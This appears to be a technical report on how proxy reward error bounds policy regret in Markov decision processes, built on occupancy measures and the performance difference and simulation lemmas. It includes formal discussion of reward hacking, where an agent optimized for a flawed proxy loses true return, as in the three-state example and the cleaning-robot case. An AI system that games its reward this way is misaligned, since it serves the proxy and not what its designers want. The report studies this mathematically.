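# How reward error bounds policy regret: occupancy measures, coverage and the discount horizon

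## Rewards, occupancy measures and regret

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes a series of actions and receives a number, the reward, for each. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Designers have to supply the reward, but for a complicated task they can rarely write down or learn exactly what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law, many of which are hard to measure. In practice, designers optimize a proxy reward r̂ instead of the true reward r that they care about.

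Policy regret is the amount of true reward a policy loses when it is optimal for r̂ instead of the true reward r. Several theorems bound this loss. The bounds depend on the size of the error r̂ − r, where the error occurs, how much time the optimized policy spends there, and how far into the future rewards count. They apply equally to hand-written rewards and to reward models learned from human judgements.

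### Markov decision processes and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P, a reward function r, a discount factor γ and a distribution μ for the first state. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent sees the current state s_t, takes an action a_t, collects the reward r(s_t, a_t) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s_t, a_t). The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history. The sets of states and actions are finite in what follows.

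A policy π gives the probability of each action, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Under a Markov policy (often called "stationary" or "memoryless"), the probabilities depend only on the current state, so a table of numbers π(a | s) describes the policy completely. A Markov policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state.

Future rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1, and the return of a policy is the expected weighted sum:

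J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one received now. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a second interpretation of the discount factor, in which rewards keep their full value but the episode ends with probability 1−γ after each step. The expected total reward then equals the discounted return, and the episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This number is the effective horizon, a term that Jamieson, in *Course Logistics & MDP Fundamentals*, uses for discounted problems by analogy with problems that stop after a fixed number of steps. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100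 steps carry only 63% of the total weight, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

A process with three states can illustrate most of the theory. The agent starts in state S, where it can go left to state G or right to state M, and it then stays in that state forever. The true reward depends only on the state: 0 at S, 0.8 at G and 0 at M. The discount factor is 0.99. Since the agent only has a choice at the first step, the probability p of going right fully describes a policy. A policy that always goes left collects nothing at the first step and 0.8 at every later one, so its return is 0.8 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.8 × 99 = 79.2. A policy that always goes right has return 0, and in general the return is 79.2 × (1−p).

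### Occupancy measures

Return is a sum over time, which makes it awkward to compare with an error in the reward, since such an error belongs to a state and an action. The occupancy measure converts one into the other. For a policy π it is

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) × [ Pr(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ Pr(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² Pr(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + … ]

where the probabilities are those that arise when the agent follows π. The factor 1−γ makes the numbers add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, so d^π is itself a probability distribution: the discounted share of time that π spends on each pair. In terms of episodes that end at random, d^π(s, a) is the probability that the episode's last step finds the agent in s taking a. Adding over actions gives the state occupancy d^π(s).

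Cevher (2025), in *Linear Programming*, derives the link with return in a few lines. Write the reward at step t as a sum over all pairs (s, a), where each term is r(s, a) if the agent is at that pair at step t and 0 otherwise. Take the expectation, which replaces "is at that pair" by a probability. Then exchange the order of the sums, so that the sum over time comes first for each pair; bounded rewards and γ < 1 make the exchange legitimate. What multiplies r(s, a) is now the discounted sum of probabilities in the definition of d^π, without its factor 1−γ. Hence

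J_r(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) r(s, a)

Return is the effective horizon times the average reward under the occupancy measure d^π. The start state, the transition probabilities and the policy affect the return only through d^π. For a fixed policy, d^π does not depend on the reward, so the return is linear in r. If r̂ = r + e, the policy's return under r̂ is its return under r plus its return under e.

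In this report, occupancies sum to 1 and returns are plain discounted sums. Conventions differ between papers by a factor of 1/(1−γ). *Discounted MDP* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) omits the factor 1−γ from the occupancy, so occupancies sum to the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues include it in both the occupancy and the return, so the always-left policy has a return of 0.792 on their scale instead of 79.2.

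### The flow equations

Not every probability distribution over states and actions is the occupancy measure of some policy. In the three-state process no policy can spend all its time in G, because the agent has to begin in S. The flow equations express the constraint. For every state s,

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The first term on the right is the share that comes from starting in s, and the second is the inflow from every state-action pair that can lead to s, discounted by one step.

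The training policy, which supplies the data, goes right 1% of the time. The agent never returns to S, so the occupancy of S is 1−γ = 0.01, of which 0.0099 belongs to "left" and 0.0001 to "right". State G is reached from "left" and from itself, so d(G) = 0.99 × (0.0099 + d(G)), which gives d(G) = 0.9801. Likewise, d(M) = 0.99 × (0.0001 + d(M)), which gives d(M) = 0.0099. The table lists these occupancies alongside those of the two deterministic policies.

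| State | True reward | Occupancy, training policy | Occupancy, always left | Occupancy, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.99 |

As a check, the training policy's mean true reward is 0.9801 × 0.8 = 0.78408. Multiplying this by the effective horizon of 100 gives a return of 78.408, which agrees with 79.2 × 0.99. The share of S would be larger with a shorter horizon, reaching 0.3 at γ = 0.7. In Cevher's plots of a grid world, the starting point likewise has less influence as γ rises from 0.7 to 0.99.

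Agarwal and colleagues state that non-negative numbers satisfy the flow equations exactly when they form the occupancy measure of some Markov policy. Since the equations are linear, the possible occupancies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancies, meaning all their weighted averages. Finding an optimal policy then means maximizing a linear function over this polytope, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at some corner. In the three-state process, the polytope is a line segment with "always left" at one end and "always right" at the other, and the training policy is one hundredth of the way along.

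Policies with memory add nothing to the set. Take any policy π, however it uses the past, and let a Markov policy π′ choose action a in state s with probability

π′(a | s) = d^π(s, a) / d^π(s)

which is the fraction of its time in s that π devotes to a. (In states that π never visits, any choice will do.) The flow equations hold for π whatever its memory, because the next state depends only on the current pair. Putting d^π(s) π′(a | s) in place of d^π(s, a) turns them into linear equations in the state occupancies alone, one per state, and the state occupancies of π′ satisfy the same equations. For γ < 1 these have exactly one solution. So π and π′ have equal occupancies, and equal returns under every reward function of state and action.

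Two policies can have the same occupancy measure and still behave differently. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, a and b, and a policy takes a at the first step and b ever after. At γ = 0.99 the occupancy of a is 0.01. The Markov policy with the same occupancy takes a with probability 0.01 at every step, so it may take a late, or several times. The two policies have the same expected return under every reward of the form r(s, a), but they would score differently on an objective such as "take a exactly once". The course notes *The Fundamental Theorem* also warn that the match holds only for the given distribution of first states, so two policies with matching occupancies may have different returns from a different start.

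*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof of this result to a 1988 paper by Borkar. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, extended it to continuous states and found exceptions when total occupancy is infinite, which discounting rules out. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses it to replace a history-dependent policy with one that depends only on a summary state. In the analysis of reward error, the result implies that any bound that holds for all occupancy measures also holds for all policies, including those with memory.

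### Policy regret and the proxy

Let π* be a policy that is optimal for the true reward and π̂ one that is optimal for the proxy. The regret of π̂ is

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂)

and it is never negative. Guarantees in reinforcement learning often take the form of an upper bound on this gap, as in the exercises that Jamieson (2026), in *Homework 1*, sets on approximately optimal policies. (In work on learning by trial and error, "regret" often means the loss that an agent accumulates while it learns. Here it concerns one finished policy.) Regret has the units of the reward, so multiplying r by ten multiplies the regret by ten.

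Several policies may be optimal for r̂ and have very different regrets. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) discusses a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1, under a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning the whole house are both optimal for this proxy, but the first has regret 2 and the second has regret 0. A regret bound has to cover the worse policy unless something else breaks the tie.

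"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Because return is linear in the occupancies, hackability is very hard to avoid. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Some disagreement between r̂ and r is therefore close to inevitable, and regret measures how much return under r is lost because of it.

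Suppose a proxy for the three-state process equals the true reward at S and G but assigns 1 to M, where the true reward is 0. A policy that goes right with probability p has a proxy return of 79.2 × (1−p) + 99p, or 79.2 + 19.8p. This is largest at p = 1, so π̂ always goes right. Its true return is 0 and its regret is 79.2, the maximum possible. Because the proxy return is linear in p, even a small advantage for going right moves the optimal policy all the way to that end of the segment. If the proxy assigned only 0.81 to M, going right would improve the proxy return by just 0.99, but the regret would still be 79.2.

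This is hard to detect in data from the training policy. The proxy is wrong only at M, by 1. The training policy spends 0.99% of its time there, so the proxy's mean absolute error under the training occupancy is only 0.0099, but π̂ spends 99% of its time there. The training policy's proxy return is 79.398 and its true return is 78.408, a difference of just over 1%. The proxy also meets the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires proxy and true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions of a base policy. With the training policy as the base, the correlation is about 0.51. They call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy leaves true return below that of the base policy, and here true return falls from 78.408 to 0.

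## The performance difference lemma and the simulation lemma

Regret compares two policies under one reward, but the effect of a reward error is easiest to see by comparing one policy's value under the true reward with its value under the proxy. The standard results for these two kinds of comparison are the performance difference lemma, which compares two policies in the same decision process, and the simulation lemma, which compares one policy in two decision processes. Both follow from a short identity about discounted sums.

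### The telescoping identity

Let f be any function that gives each state a number, whether or not the number has anything to do with reward. As the agent follows a policy π through states s_0, s_1, s_2, …, add up the discounted changes in f:

(γ f(s_1) − f(s_0)) + γ (γ f(s_2) − f(s_1)) + γ² (γ f(s_3) − f(s_2)) + …

The term γ f(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. Only −f(s_0) survives. (If the sum stops after T steps, γ^T f(s_T) is left over as well, but this shrinks to zero as T grows.) So the total is −f(s_0) on every path the agent could take. Adding the discounted rewards and taking expectations gives the return minus the mean of f at the start. As with return itself, the occupancy measure turns the sum over time into an average:

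J_r(π) − E_{s_0∼μ}[ f(s_0) ] = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^π, s′∼P(·|s,a)}[ r(s,a) + γ f(s′) − f(s) ]

Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in the appendix to *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to Online Learning*, prove the identity from the flow equations instead. Multiplying the flow equation for each state s by f(s) and adding over all states shows that the mean of f(s) under d^π equals (1−γ) times its mean under the initial distribution μ plus γ times the mean of f(s′). So γf(s′) − f(s) has mean −(1−γ) E_{s_0∼μ}[f(s_0)]. The identity also holds for policies with memory, because the flow equations do.

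To check the identity on the training policy of the three-state process, let f be 5 at S, 10 at G and 0 at M. Under the training occupancy, f(s) has mean 0.01 × 5 + 0.9801 × 10 = 9.851. The next state is G whenever the agent goes left from S or is already in G, so γf(s′) has mean 0.99 × 10 × (0.0099 + 0.9801) = 9.801. The mean reward is 0.78408. The right side of the identity is therefore 100 × (0.78408 + 9.801 − 9.851) = 73.408, which equals the return of 78.408 minus the starting value f(S) = 5.

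The identity also implies that adding γf(s′) − f(s) to a reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, which is the basis of potential shaping.

### Value functions and advantages

The identity becomes useful when f is a value function. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of a Markov policy π that starts in state s, so the mean of V^π over starting states is J_r(π). A related quantity fixes the first action too:

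Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_{s′∼P(·|s,a)}[ V^π(s′) ]

This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

The advantage measures what the agent gains by choosing a for one step instead of following π. If the agent draws a from π, the average advantage is zero, because V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over actions drawn from π. Some policy is optimal from every starting state, and its advantages are never positive.

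In the three-state process, G has value 0.8 × 100 = 80 and M has value 0 under every policy. The two deterministic policies have the following values at S under the true reward.

| Quantity at S | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Value of S | 79.2 | 0 |
| Q of going left | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Q of going right | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of going left | 0 | 79.2 |
| Advantage of going right | −79.2 | 0 |

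Advantages at G and M are zero for both policies, since the agent has nothing to choose there.

### The performance difference lemma

Take two policies π and π′. Let π′ generate the states and actions, and let f be V^π. For a given state and action, the mean of r(s,a) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s) over next states is exactly the advantage A^π(s,a). The telescoping identity becomes

J_r(π′) − J_r(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^{π′}}[ A^π(s,a) ]

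This equality is the performance difference lemma. The reward, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor are the same for both policies, and neither policy has to be optimal or close to the other. The advantages are those of π, while the states and actions come from following π′. The policy π must be Markov so that V^π depends only on the state, but π′ may have memory.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, stated the lemma for discounted problems and proved it by the same cancellation. They multiply all values by 1−γ, which leaves the formula unchanged because it scales both sides equally. MIT's *Recitation 8 Handout* (2022) gives the proof in reverse, starting from the discounted sum of advantages and expanding each one until the value terms cancel.

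*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) explains the lemma by switching from π to π′ one step at a time. If the agent follows π′ for the first step and π afterwards, its expected return changes by the expected advantage of that first action. Following π′ for a second step changes the expected return again, by γ times the expected advantage at the state the agent has then reached. Each further step adds a similar term, until the agent follows π′ throughout. The states in the sum are those that π′ reaches, because the agent has followed π′ up to each switch, and the advantages are those of π, because the agent follows π afterwards. Kakade also proves a version for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps.

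### Averaging over the learned policy's states or the optimal policy's

Regret involves π* and π̂, and the lemma can express it in two ways. With π* as the policy that supplies the advantages,

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^{π̂}}[ −A^{π*}(s,a) ]

Here the average is over the learned policy's states, and each term is the amount lost by one action if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. In the three-state process, π̂ always goes right. It spends 1% of its discounted time at S, where its action has advantage −79.2, so the regret is 100 × 0.01 × 79.2 = 79.2. It spends the other 99% at M, which adds nothing to the regret because even an optimal policy could collect no true reward from there.

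Exchanging the roles gives

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^{π*}}[ A^{π̂}(s,a) ]

The average is now over the states the optimal policy visits, and each term is the gain from taking one optimal action and then following π̂. The optimal policy goes left at S, which has an advantage of 79.2 over π̂, and this again accounts for the whole regret.

The two versions always give the same total, but they can divide it differently between states. Suppose M had an exit, an extra action that leads to G. The optimal policy would still go left at S, and it would take the exit if it reached M. Under the proxy, M is still worth 1 per step and G 0.8, so π̂ would still go right and stay in M. Its regret would still be 79.2.

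Measured by the optimal policy's advantages, going right at S is now a small mistake, because it delays the arrival at G by only one step and so loses 1% of 79.2, or 0.792. Staying in M for one more step loses the same amount. Since π̂ spends 1% of its time at S and 99% at M, S accounts for 0.792 of the regret and M for 78.408. In the other version, S accounts for all 79.2, because the optimal policy never visits M and an agent that follows π̂ after going right never leaves it. How much of the regret is attributed to each state therefore depends on which policy the agent is assumed to follow after each action.

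Which version is more useful depends on whose values are known approximately. One of Jamieson's exercises starts with an estimate Q̂ of the optimal policy's Q-values that is wrong by at most ε everywhere, and a learned policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. In any state, the chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the optimal action's. Its true Q-value can therefore be at most 2ε lower, since the estimate may be up to ε too high for the chosen action and up to ε too low for the optimal one. No advantage is below −2ε, so averaging over the learned policy's states gives a regret of at most 2ε/(1−γ). This bound holds whichever states the learned policy visits, because the estimate is within ε in every state.

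If the known values are those of the learned policy, the regret depends on the states that the optimal policy visits. Kakade analyses an algorithm that builds a policy for a T-step problem backwards from the last step, using regression to estimate the value of each action. The regret is at most 2T times the regression error averaged over the states and times that an optimal policy visits. Kakade compares this to supervised learning with an unknown test distribution, because the regression has to be accurate on states that only a good policy would reach. Replacing the average with the largest advantage anywhere also gives a valid bound, but hides the dependence on the optimal policy's states.

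Kakade and Langford call the underlying problem a "measure mismatch". Suppose an algorithm changes π slightly by following another policy with a small probability α at each step. To first order in α, the return changes by α/(1−γ) times the other policy's average advantage over the states π visits. But the gap between π's return and the optimal return depends on advantages in the states π* visits. The algorithm can therefore find almost no improvement while π is still far from optimal.

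One example is a chain of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. In a chain of length 50, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal from the far end, while one that always moves towards the goal needs about 50. The random policy almost never reaches the states near the goal, where a better action would make a large difference, so its average advantages are close to zero.

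Kakade and Langford also bound the effect of this mismatch on regret. If no policy has an advantage above ε when averaged over the states that π visits, the regret of π is at most ε/(1−γ) times the largest ratio d^{π*}(s)/d^π(s). If π* visits a state that π never visits, the ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma compares the value of a fixed policy in two decision processes. Let M be a process with reward r and transition probabilities P, and let M̂ be a model of it with reward r̂ and transition probabilities P̂. Both have the same states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor. A Markov policy π has value V^π in M and V̂^π in M̂.

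Apply the telescoping identity to π in M, with f equal to V̂^π. The value in the model satisfies its own one-step equation, known as the Bellman equation:

V̂^π(s) = E_{a∼π(·|s)}[ r̂(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s,a) V̂^π(s′) ]

Substituting this for the term −f(s) leaves the difference between the two processes at each step:

J_M(π) − J_M̂(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^π}[ r(s,a) − r̂(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V̂^π(s′) ]

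The subscripts M and M̂ mark the process in which the policy collects its return, and d^π is its occupancy in M. This is the exact form of the simulation lemma. Swapping M and M̂ gives a second version, with the occupancy from the model and the values from the real process. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* present that version as a second form of the performance difference lemma, for "same policy, different MDPs".

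If the transition probabilities are correct and only the reward is wrong, the sum over next states vanishes and

J_r(π) − J_r̂(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^π}[ r(s,a) − r̂(s,a) ]

This again holds because return is linear in the reward. For the policy that always goes right, the difference is 100 × 0.99 × (0 − 1) = −99.

### The classical bound

The best-known form of the simulation lemma is an inequality. Assume that all rewards, true and modelled, lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest reward error |r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| over all state-action pairs, and let ε_T be the largest L1 distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions:

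ε_T = max_{s,a} Σ_{s′} |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|

The L1 distance lies between 0 and 2, and half of it is the amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Then, for every Markov policy π,

|J_M(π) − J_M̂(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The proof bounds the two parts of the exact lemma separately. The reward part is at most ε_R at each state-action pair, so multiplying by the factor 1/(1−γ) gives the first term of the bound, ε_R/(1−γ).

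The bound on the transition part uses the fact that V̂^π lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Since P and P̂ both sum to 1, subtracting a constant from V̂^π does not change the sum of (P − P̂)V̂^π. Subtracting the midpoint of the range, 1/(2(1−γ)), leaves values of size at most 1/(2(1−γ)), so the sum is at most ε_T/(2(1−γ)). Multiplying by γ and by the factor 1/(1−γ) in front gives the second term.

A reward error adds at most ε_R of error per step, but a transition error can send the agent to a state with a much lower value. Each unit of misplaced probability can add as much as 1/(1−γ), the whole range of the value function, which explains the second factor of 1/(1−γ).

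Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a recursive proof that also uses the midpoint. They compare the two values at one state and find that the largest error x over all states satisfies

x ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γx

Solving for x gives the same bound. Without the midpoint, the transition term would be twice as large. *Approximate Planning* omits the midpoint and obtains the simpler bound D/(1−γ)², where D is the larger of ε_R and ε_T.

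Suppose a model of the three-state process has the right rewards, but in it the agent slips from G to M with probability 0.001 at each step. The L1 distance at G is 0.002, because 0.001 of the probability moves from G to M. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.99 × 0.002/(2 × 0.0001) = 9.9. In the model, the value of G is 0.8/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 72.79, so always going left returns about 72.07 instead of 79.2. The error is 7.13, somewhat below the bound. With a slip probability of 0.02, the bound would be 198, although no two returns can differ by more than 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Lobel and Parr also prove a tight version that never exceeds this maximum.

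The lemma goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, but their statement looks quite different. They require the expected reward of each state, and each individual transition probability, to be within α of its true value. To guarantee that the values of every policy agree within ε, they take α of the order of

(ε/(N T G))²

where N is the number of states, T is at least (1/(1−γ)) log(R_max/(ε(1−γ))), R_max is the largest expected reward, and G is the largest possible return over T steps. For γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and R_max = 1, T is about 461.

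In their proof, Kearns and Singh split the paths of T steps into two groups. The first group contains the paths that cross at least one transition with probability at most β. A policy takes such a path with probability at most βNT, so these paths contribute little to the return. On the remaining paths, every transition has probability above β, so an error of α changes it by a factor between 1 − α/β and 1 + α/β. The probability of the whole path then changes by a factor between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T. A smaller β makes the paths in the first group rarer but allows larger relative errors on the others. Kearns and Singh set β = √α, which is why their condition contains a square.

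In the classical bound, by contrast, the allowed error is proportional to ε. Kearns and Singh needed the lemma for an exploration algorithm, to decide how many times the agent must visit a state before its estimates there are good enough. In their analysis, that number grows with the fourth power of NTG/ε, which was enough for the polynomial running time they wanted. Lobel and Parr credit the change from single probabilities to whole next-state distributions to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford.

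### Bad decisions and reward errors

The performance difference lemma gives the exact regret of π̂ in terms of advantages under the true reward. The proxy reward r̂ does not appear in the lemma and affects the regret only through the policy that training produced. The lemma therefore shows where π̂ makes bad decisions, but not how wrong the proxy is.

In the three-state process, π̂ makes its bad decision at S, where the proxy is exactly right, while the proxy is wrong at M, where π̂ has no decision to make. The size of the error also predicts the regret poorly. If the proxy assigned 0.79 to M, π̂ would go left and have no regret. For any value above 0.8, π̂ goes right, and the advantages and regret are the same however large the error is.

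An error in the reward at M causes an error in the advantage at S because the value function includes future rewards. Under the true reward, going right at S has an advantage of −79.2 over always going left. Under the proxy that assigns 1 to M, its advantage is 99 − 79.2 = 19.8. The difference of 99 is the discounted total of the reward error the agent encounters after entering M.

The telescoping identity can also show both effects at once. Let π′ collect the true reward, and let f be the value of π under the proxy. Writing Â^π for the advantage under the proxy,

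J_r(π′) − J_r̂(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^{π′}}[ Â^π(s,a) + r(s,a) − r̂(s,a) ]

*Approximate Planning* lists a third form of the performance difference lemma, in which both the policy and the process change. Here the processes differ only in their rewards. Let π′ always go right and π always go left. The right side is 100 × (0.01 × 19.8 − 0.99 × 1) = 19.8 − 99 = −79.2. The left side is 0 − 79.2 = −79.2, because the proxy gives π its correct return of 79.2. The decision at S now counts as a gain of 19.8, as it does under the proxy, but the reward error at M subtracts 99, which leaves a loss of 79.2.

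## Regret when the reward error is small everywhere

Policy regret compares the true returns of π* and π̂, whereas the proxy's error shows up in the difference between the true return and the proxy return of a single policy. To connect the two, go from the true return of π* to its proxy return, then to the proxy return of π̂, and finally to the true return of π̂:

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) = [J_r(π*) − J_r̂(π*)] + [J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂)] + [J_r̂(π̂) − J_r(π̂)]

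The proxy returns on the right cancel, so the equality holds for any two policies. The first bracket is how much the proxy underestimates the return of π*, the second is the proxy return of π* minus that of π̂, and the third is how much the proxy overestimates the return of π̂. If π̂ is optimal for the proxy, the second bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂.

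By the simulation lemma, the underestimate of π*'s return is the effective horizon times the average of r − r̂ under π*'s occupancy measure, and the overestimate of π̂'s return is the effective horizon times the average of r̂ − r under π̂'s occupancy measure.

In the three-state process with the proxy that assigns 1 to M, the underestimate of π* is 0, the proxy-return gap is 79.2 − 99 = −19.8, and the overestimate of π̂ is 99. These add up to the regret, 79.2.

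### The uniform bound

Suppose that |r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| is at most ε for every state-action pair. The average error under any occupancy measure is then at most ε too, so the underestimate of π* and the overestimate of π̂ are each at most ε/(1−γ). The proxy-return gap can only lower the total. Leaving it out gives

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

The bound above does not depend on the number of states or the transition probabilities. Lobel and Parr use the same three terms for models whose transition probabilities may also be wrong, and bound the regret by twice the simulation lemma's bound on value error. When only the reward is wrong, their tight version of the lemma reduces to ε/(1−γ), so their regret bound does not improve on the one above.

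For the proxy that assigns 1 to M, ε is 1 and the bound is 200, although no policy in this process can lose more than 79.2. Of the 120.8 difference, 100 comes from allowing for the possibility that the proxy underestimates π*'s return, which it does not do here. Leaving out the proxy-return gap adds 19.8, and allowing for an error at S adds 1. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so the bound is only informative when ε is below 0.5.

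No factor smaller than 2 in the regret bound 2ε/(1−γ) would be valid for all processes. Suppose a single state has two actions, a and b, that both lead back to it. The true reward is 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and the proxy assigns 0.5 to both, so ε = 0.1. Either action is optimal for the proxy. If training settles on b, the regret at γ = 0.99 is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which equals the bound. The regret can also come arbitrarily close to the bound without a tie, because the proxy can slightly prefer b while the true reward for a is higher by slightly less than 2ε.

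The bound is tight here because, at every step, the proxy underestimates the reward of the better choice by ε and overestimates that of the worse one by ε, and it gives the two equal returns. All three proxies in the table lead to the same regret in the three-state process.

| Proxy reward at G and M | Underestimate of π* | Proxy-return gap | Overestimate of π̂ | Regret | Uniform bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
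| 0.8 and 1 | 0 | −19.8 | 99 | 79.2 | 200 |
| 0.8 and 0.81 | 0 | −0.99 | 80.19 | 79.2 | 162 |
| 0.4 and 0.4, π̂ goes right | 39.6 | 0 | 39.6 | 79.2 | 80 |

A small enough uniform error rules out regret. If ε is below 0.396, the bound for the three-state process is below 79.2. The two deterministic policies have regrets of 0 and 79.2, so π̂ must go left. The same reasoning works in any finite process, because it has finitely many deterministic policies and so a smallest non-zero regret.

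Training rarely finds the exact optimum of the proxy, so the lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* add a term to the bound. Let η be the amount by which the trained policy's proxy return falls short of the best possible proxy return. The proxy-return gap is then at most η instead of at most 0, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ) + η. The η term has no factor of 1/(1−γ) because η is already a difference between whole returns.

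A larger η loosens the bound on regret but doesn't necessarily increase the regret itself. In the three-state process, a policy that goes right half of the time has a proxy return of 89.1, which is 9.9 short of the optimum. The bound rises from 200 to 209.9, but the regret falls from 79.2 to 39.6 because this policy spends half as much time at M.

### Why overestimates matter more

The two directions of error can have separate limits. If the proxy is nowhere more than ε₋ too low and nowhere more than ε₊ too high, the same argument gives a regret of at most (ε₋ + ε₊)/(1−γ). The proxy that assigns 1 to M is never too low, so this bound is 100 instead of 200. (Adding a constant to every proxy reward changes no decisions, and it leaves the sum ε₋ + ε₊ unchanged as well.)

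The directions also differ in where the error has to be small. Underestimates matter along the path of π*, which depends only on the task. Overestimates matter along the path of π̂, which depends on the proxy, so nobody knows before training which states it will visit. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that makes the difference explicit. They state it for any choice that maximizes a proxy objective. For policies it becomes

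J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ min_π { [J_r(π*) − J_r(π)] + [J_r(π) − J_r̂(π)] } + max_π { J_r̂(π) − J_r(π) }

The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy, not necessarily π*, that the proxy does not underestimate much. Suppose the agent in S could also go to a state G′ worth 0.79 per step, and the proxy is right about G′ but assigns 0 to G and M. The proxy underestimates the optimal policy by 79.2, but π̂ goes to G′ and loses only 0.99. The maximum is small only if the proxy overestimates no policy by much. One bad policy with a high enough proxy return is sufficient to cause large regret.

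Buckman and colleagues show that their bound is tight with an example of two options, worth 0 and 1, in which the proxy assigns 1 to both. If the tie goes to the worse option, the regret and the bound are both 1. The proxy is right about the better option, so all of the regret comes from overestimating the worse one. (The printed proof breaks the tie in favour of the better option, which would give no regret.)

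Optimization also tends to select overestimated policies. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that this can happen even when the estimates are unbiased. For learning from a fixed dataset, it splits the regret into estimation errors along the learned policy's path, estimation errors along the optimal policy's path, and an optimization error. In the paper's simplest case, the agent chooses once between several actions and estimates the value of each by averaging its rewards in the data, so every estimate is right on average. The optimal action does not depend on the data, so its expected error is zero. But the learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate, which is likely to be one that noise has pushed up.

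Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the data contain enough trials of it to make its estimate practically exact. A second action is worth 0, and the data contain one trial of it, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The second action's estimate exceeds 0.5 with probability 31%, and when it does, it averages 1.14. With ten such actions instead of one, an agent that picks the highest estimate chooses one of them about 97% of the time.

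Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic tasks often come close to the worst case. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and most datasets leave the values of most policies very uncertain. Some bad policies will therefore have high estimated values, and the optimizer will probably choose one of them. This argument is informal and fits estimation noise better than a hand-written reward with a single flaw, where the only overestimated policies are those that exploit the flaw.

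One remedy is to lower the proxy wherever it may be too high. Suppose the designers know a margin Γ(s,a) that is at least as large as the reward error at every state-action pair, and they optimize r̂ − Γ. The lowered proxy never exceeds the true reward, so it cannot overestimate any policy, and it is too low by at most 2Γ. The regret is therefore at most

(2/(1−γ)) × E_{(s,a)∼d^{π*}}[ Γ(s,a) ]

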